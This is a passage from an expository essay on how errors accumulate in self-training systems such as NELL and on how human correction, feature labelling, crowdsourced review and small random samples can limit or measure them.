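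| New errors per error (r) | Share removed (c) | After 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 2,887 | 32,402 | 392,504 | none |
| 0.05 | 4% | 2,078 | 7,363 | 16,840 | none |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1,275 | 1,599 | 1,634 | 1,636 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 1,685 | 3,352 | 4,174 | 4,615 |

Removing 4% of the errors each round falls just short of the threshold, so the errors never stop growing. After 100 rounds there are still about 96% fewer errors than there would be with no correction, so a team could easily mistake this for success. Removing 10% makes the total level off, but well above zero because new errors keep appearing.

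The last row shows the same 4% effort after people have also removed some bad patterns, which lowers r. The threshold falls to about 2%, so 4% is now enough to keep the total bounded.

The model's assumption that people remove a fixed share of the errors is optimistic, since a team usually has a fixed number of hours. Suppose the team can find and delete 200 errors per round, r is 0.05, and other causes add 100 errors per round. At 2,000 errors, the existing errors produce 100 more and other causes add 100, so the team can only keep the total constant. If the system starts with 1,000 errors, the team will eventually clear them, but if it starts with 3,000, errors will accumulate faster than the team can delete them. This is a good reason to use the team's hours early.

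It is hard to say whether NELL was above or below this threshold. Its false beliefs accumulated faster as the 67-day run went on, but harder material would cause that by raising b, even if r were zero.

Some errors also cause far more new errors than others. Li and colleagues attributed most drift to particular "drifting points", some of which were true beliefs. Deleting errors at random leaves most of these points in place.

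### Where the correction lands

According to a New York Times report reproduced on the blog Moral Machines (2010), NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good and had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it read "I deleted my files", it labeled files as probably baked goods too. Mitchell, who called the result an "avalanche of mistakes", corrected the original error and restarted NELL's learning of the category.

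A reviewer who notices "files" among the baked goods could step in at several points:

| Correction | Effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "files" | Removes one false belief | The pattern finds "files" again in the next round |
| Delete "Internet cookies" | Removes the belief that taught the pattern | The pattern and everything it found may stay |
| Delete the pattern "I deleted my X" | Stops it from finding anything else | Its earlier finds stay unless the program withdraws them |
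| Add a category for computer files that excludes baked goods | Supplies counterexamples to many patterns at once | It blocks names that belong in both categories, such as "cookies" |

Marking "files" as a negative example is better than deleting it, because it gives the program evidence against the pattern. The 2010 clean-ups included some negative examples.

Tracing a correction through its consequences requires a record of where each belief came from, called its provenance. Carlson and colleagues made keeping such records one of NELL's design principles. When a pattern is deleted, a program with these records can withdraw everything that depended on it and has no other support, much as Li and colleagues' program did with its drifting points.

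The records can still be misleading if two sources of support have the same origin, as they did for "persistent cookies". After a reviewer deletes the text pattern, the word ending still counts as independent support.

When tracing is too slow, a date can serve as a crude substitute. NELL's developers often deleted everything a predicate had gained after a chosen iteration. The samples from the 67-day run give a rough idea of what this would have cost if they had deleted everything after iteration 22:

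- **Card games** would have lost 3,024 beliefs, of which only about 110 were true.
- **Trophies won by teams** would have lost 278 beliefs, about 152 of them true. Precision would have risen from about 65% to 88%, but the predicate would have kept only about 40% of its true beliefs.

The cut-off therefore works well on a category that has collapsed and badly on one that is slowly getting worse.

Another shortcut works because errors tend to resemble each other. In a method from Vyas and Pantel, described in Neumann's 2011 lecture slides *Entity Set Refinement & Semantic Labeling of Entity Sets*, a person identifies one wrong entry in a list and the program deletes everything very similar to it. Tagging five to ten errors raised the lists' R-precision by 26% to 51%. R-precision is the share of correct entries among the top R results, where R is the number of true members.

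This is a lot of improvement for a few minutes' work, but it depends on the errors being unlike the right answers. In a list of national capitals, most of the errors are other large cities. A program that removes the features these cities share will also remove some of the evidence for Paris and Tokyo, which are also large.

### Labelling clues instead of examples

Carlson and colleagues wanted people to judge patterns as well as beliefs. A reviewer can take just seconds to reject "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods, and that one answer applies to every phrase the pattern would find. The idea came partly from *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (2009), in which Druck, Settles and McCallum measured how much time it saves.

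In one study, programs divided apartment advertisements into 11 fields, such as rent and contact details, and academic references into 13, such as author and title. People could label an example by marking each word in an advertisement with its field, or label a feature by stating, for instance, that the word "call" usually indicates contact details. In preliminary tests, people took about 4 seconds to label a feature, 2 seconds to skip one they were unsure about, and 0.7 seconds per word to label an example. In ten minutes, they could therefore label about seven advertisements or up to 150 features.

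The main experiments simulated ten minutes of labelling by a person who always knew the right answer. The table gives the percentage of words that each program then put in the correct field.

| What the person labelled | Advertisements | References |
|---|---|---|
| Examples the program was least sure of | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Features chosen at random | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| The most frequent features | 71.6 | 79.8 |
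| Features chosen by uncertainty and frequency | 74.6 | 88.1 |

The choice of questions mattered more than switching from examples to features. On the references, random features were barely better than well-chosen examples, and frequent features were worse.

The best method scored each feature by

log(C) × U,

where C is how often the feature occurs and U is the program's average uncertainty at those places. The logarithm is there to stop very common words from winning every time. A word that occurs 1,000 times gets only three times the weight of a word that occurs ten times.

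Druck and colleagues also tested three real people, all of whom got better results by labelling features than by labelling examples. The test was very small, and the two approaches used different training methods, so the gain does not come entirely from the type of label.

Some later systems let the model suggest the clues. *Combining Probabilistic Logic and Deep Learning for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a neural network that starts with a few labelling rules and repeatedly proposes more. The program can add each new rule directly, which is self-training, or show it to an expert first. The expert reviews each rule once instead of every label it produces, much as NELL's developers did with the basketball rule.

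### Choosing what to ask, and whom

In active learning, the program chooses which questions to put to a person, usually about the cases where its confidence is lowest. This is risky after self-training, because new errors can appear among the most confident answers, as they did in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues. Some of the questions should therefore cover high-confidence answers.

Another approach is to ask people about the rules that would do the most damage if they were wrong. Pedro and Hruschka (2012), in *Collective Intelligence as a Source for Machine Learning Self-Supervision*, selected the 10% of NELL's rules that most affected its knowledge. Their program turned each rule into a question, posted it on the public website Yahoo! Answers and tried to work out from the replies whether people accepted the rule.

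When the program asked for a yes or no, individual replies agreed with the NELL developers' verdicts 66% of the time. Combining the replies to each question into a single verdict lowered agreement to 60%. When the program didn't ask for a yes or no, agreement was 61% for individual replies and 54% for combined verdicts.

These results are worse than they look. If the published precision and recall refer to accepted rules, the developers had accepted roughly 60% to 70% of the rules, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have agreed with them about as often as the public did. The individual replies still had some value, because when a person answered yes, the developers had also accepted the rule 81% of the time.

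The trouble arose partly because the public read the rules more strictly than the developers did. One rule was that a team in the NHL plays hockey, and users objected that NHL could also stand for New Hampshire Lacrosse.

The program also discarded replies it could not interpret. One question was whether an athlete whose coach coaches a team must play for that team. A user replied that this was false "unless you postulate that coach z coaches team y exclusively". This reply named the condition the rule was missing, so it was probably the most useful of the five in the example, but the program discarded it as too complicated.

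Pedro, Appel and Hruschka (2013), in *Autonomously Reviewing and Validating the Knowledge Base of a Never-Ending Learning System*, used a program called Prophet to find suspicious combinations of beliefs, then asked the public to check them. Prophet might find, for example, that most teams with a certain trophy play football, and then flag a team that has the trophy but supposedly plays basketball. It flagged 82 pairs of beliefs from iteration 100, and the public sent 602 replies. People found at least one error in 39 pairs, accepted both beliefs in 40 and left three unresolved.

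Prophet's 39 out of 82, or 48%, is a little better than a random choice would have done. About two thirds of the pairs combined a team's sport with a trophy. In the 67-day run, almost all of NELL's beliefs about sports and about 65% of its beliefs about trophies were right, so a random pair would have contained an error roughly 36% of the time.

The false alarms were still informative. One pair stated that Manchester United plays basketball and that it won the UEFA Champions League, a football competition. People accepted both beliefs, which were correct because the name refers to a basketball team as well as the football club. The mistake was treating the two teams as one.

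### Estimating accuracy from a few checks

Feedback like NELL's cannot measure the accuracy of a knowledge base, because people choose what to look at and report only the mistakes they notice. A small random sample measures accuracy better than a large number of complaints.

If a share p of the beliefs is true and people check n of them at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

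In October 2010 NELL had 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87%, according to Kurzweil Library's *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010). Estimating that accuracy to within five points takes about 174 checks. It would take about the same number for 117 million facts, because the size of a large collection hardly affects the margin of error.

But the average doesn't show which predicates have gone wrong. Estimating the accuracy of each of the 490 predicates NELL had that month just as precisely would take people about 85,000 checks, roughly the number of beliefs they marked wrong in nearly five years.

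KGEval, a method that Ojha and Talukdar published in 2017, reduces the number of checks by using the links between beliefs. If a person confirms that the Pittsburgh Pirates play baseball, the program can infer that the Pirates are a team and baseball is a sport. KGEval tries to ask the questions whose answers settle the most other beliefs. Finding the best set of questions is computationally infeasible for a large knowledge base, but picking the most useful question at each step gives a result provably not far from the best, because each further question tends to add less than the one before. Ojha and Talukdar report more accurate estimates than other methods, from fewer human judgements.

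The savings depend on the links between beliefs being right. If the type rules contain a mistake, KGEval will spread a correct human judgement to beliefs which that judgement doesn't support. Checking a random sample doesn't rely on these links.

### Small label budgets for language models

In the vote-training experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, known answers to 1% of the problems, or about 174, were enough to stop training before the collapse. If a model is right half the time, that many problems measure its accuracy to within about seven percentage points. That is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of two or three points. A kind of error that affects one answer in 1,000 is even harder to detect, because it would appear in a random sample of 174 only about 16% of the time.

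The researchers used these labels only to decide when to stop training, so labels for 1% of the answers could preserve the model's peak performance but not raise it. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on 5% or 20% of the answers.

How training uses human labels can matter as much as how many there are. Arazo and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with the same 500 human labels made far fewer errors when every batch had to include some of them. Human answers can also have unintended effects. Sumit and colleagues found that a language model became underconfident after they mixed correct answers into its training data.

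### Correcting a belief that has no entry

All the corrections to NELL relied on its beliefs being separate entries in a database. If a language model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, there is no single entry to correct. Its answer depends on many parameters that also affect other answers, and there is no record of which other beliefs were derived from the wrong date.

Developers can remove the examples that caused the error and train again, but this is only practical if they have kept the data and an earlier version of the model. Dodgson and colleagues retrained the original model on stored records in each round, so they could have dropped a bad record before the next round. In the loop that Sumit and colleagues studied, each round started from the previous round's model, so deleting an old answer would have changed nothing unless the researchers also repeated every later round.

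Subliminal Learning shows that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, so even a reviewer who reads every example may not recognise which ones to remove.

The other option is to train the model on the right answer. This changes the probabilities of its answers without deleting the wrong one, and the correction may not hold for every way of asking the question. A model may give the right date when asked directly and still use the wrong one when it works out how long the treaty lasted.

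Further self-training can also undo a partial correction. Suppose a model gives the wrong date 90% of the time, and people's corrections reduce this to 60%. If the model then trains on its own majority vote, the wrong date still wins and becomes more common again. If the corrections had reduced it to 40%, the right date could have won, and the same training would then have made the wrong one rarer. So in this kind of loop, a correction has to be large enough to change the result of the vote, or people have to repeat it every round.

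### When the person is wrong

People also make mistakes, and a self-training system usually gives their labels extra weight. Arazo and colleagues had human labels for 500 of 50,000 images and reserved 16 places in each batch of 100 for those images, so each one appeared about 19 times as often as any other image. The network therefore trains on a wrong human label about 19 times as often as on a wrong pseudo-label, and no later round will revise the human label.

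Experts can choose unhelpful examples even when they label every one correctly. Vyas, Pantel and Crestan (2009) studied the seeds that human editors chose for expanding lists of names and found that these seeds performed well below the average random set. They attribute this to the editors choosing seeds that were ambiguous, untypical of the category or too similar to one another. McIntosh and Curran's results were more mixed, but in both studies, people who knew a subject well did not always know which examples would help a program.

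Negative feedback misses omissions, because people can mark a false belief only if they see it. If a program has stopped producing rare names, or never found them, reviewers see nothing to correct. The list may look better after each review while leaving out more names.

Errors are hardest for people to correct when a fluent answer comes without its evidence. NELL's reviewers could see that the system had labeled something a baked good because it fit the pattern "X are enabled in", which was obviously absurd. A person who reads two polished explanations of a legal clause may be able to judge them only by how convincing they sound.

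A person in that position is like the flawed synthetic-data filter that accepted one kind of wrong answer more often than right ones, so accuracy rose at first and then fell. The person would need a way to check answers, such as a source to look up, a program to run or the records the claim was based on, because judging more answers without one would not help.
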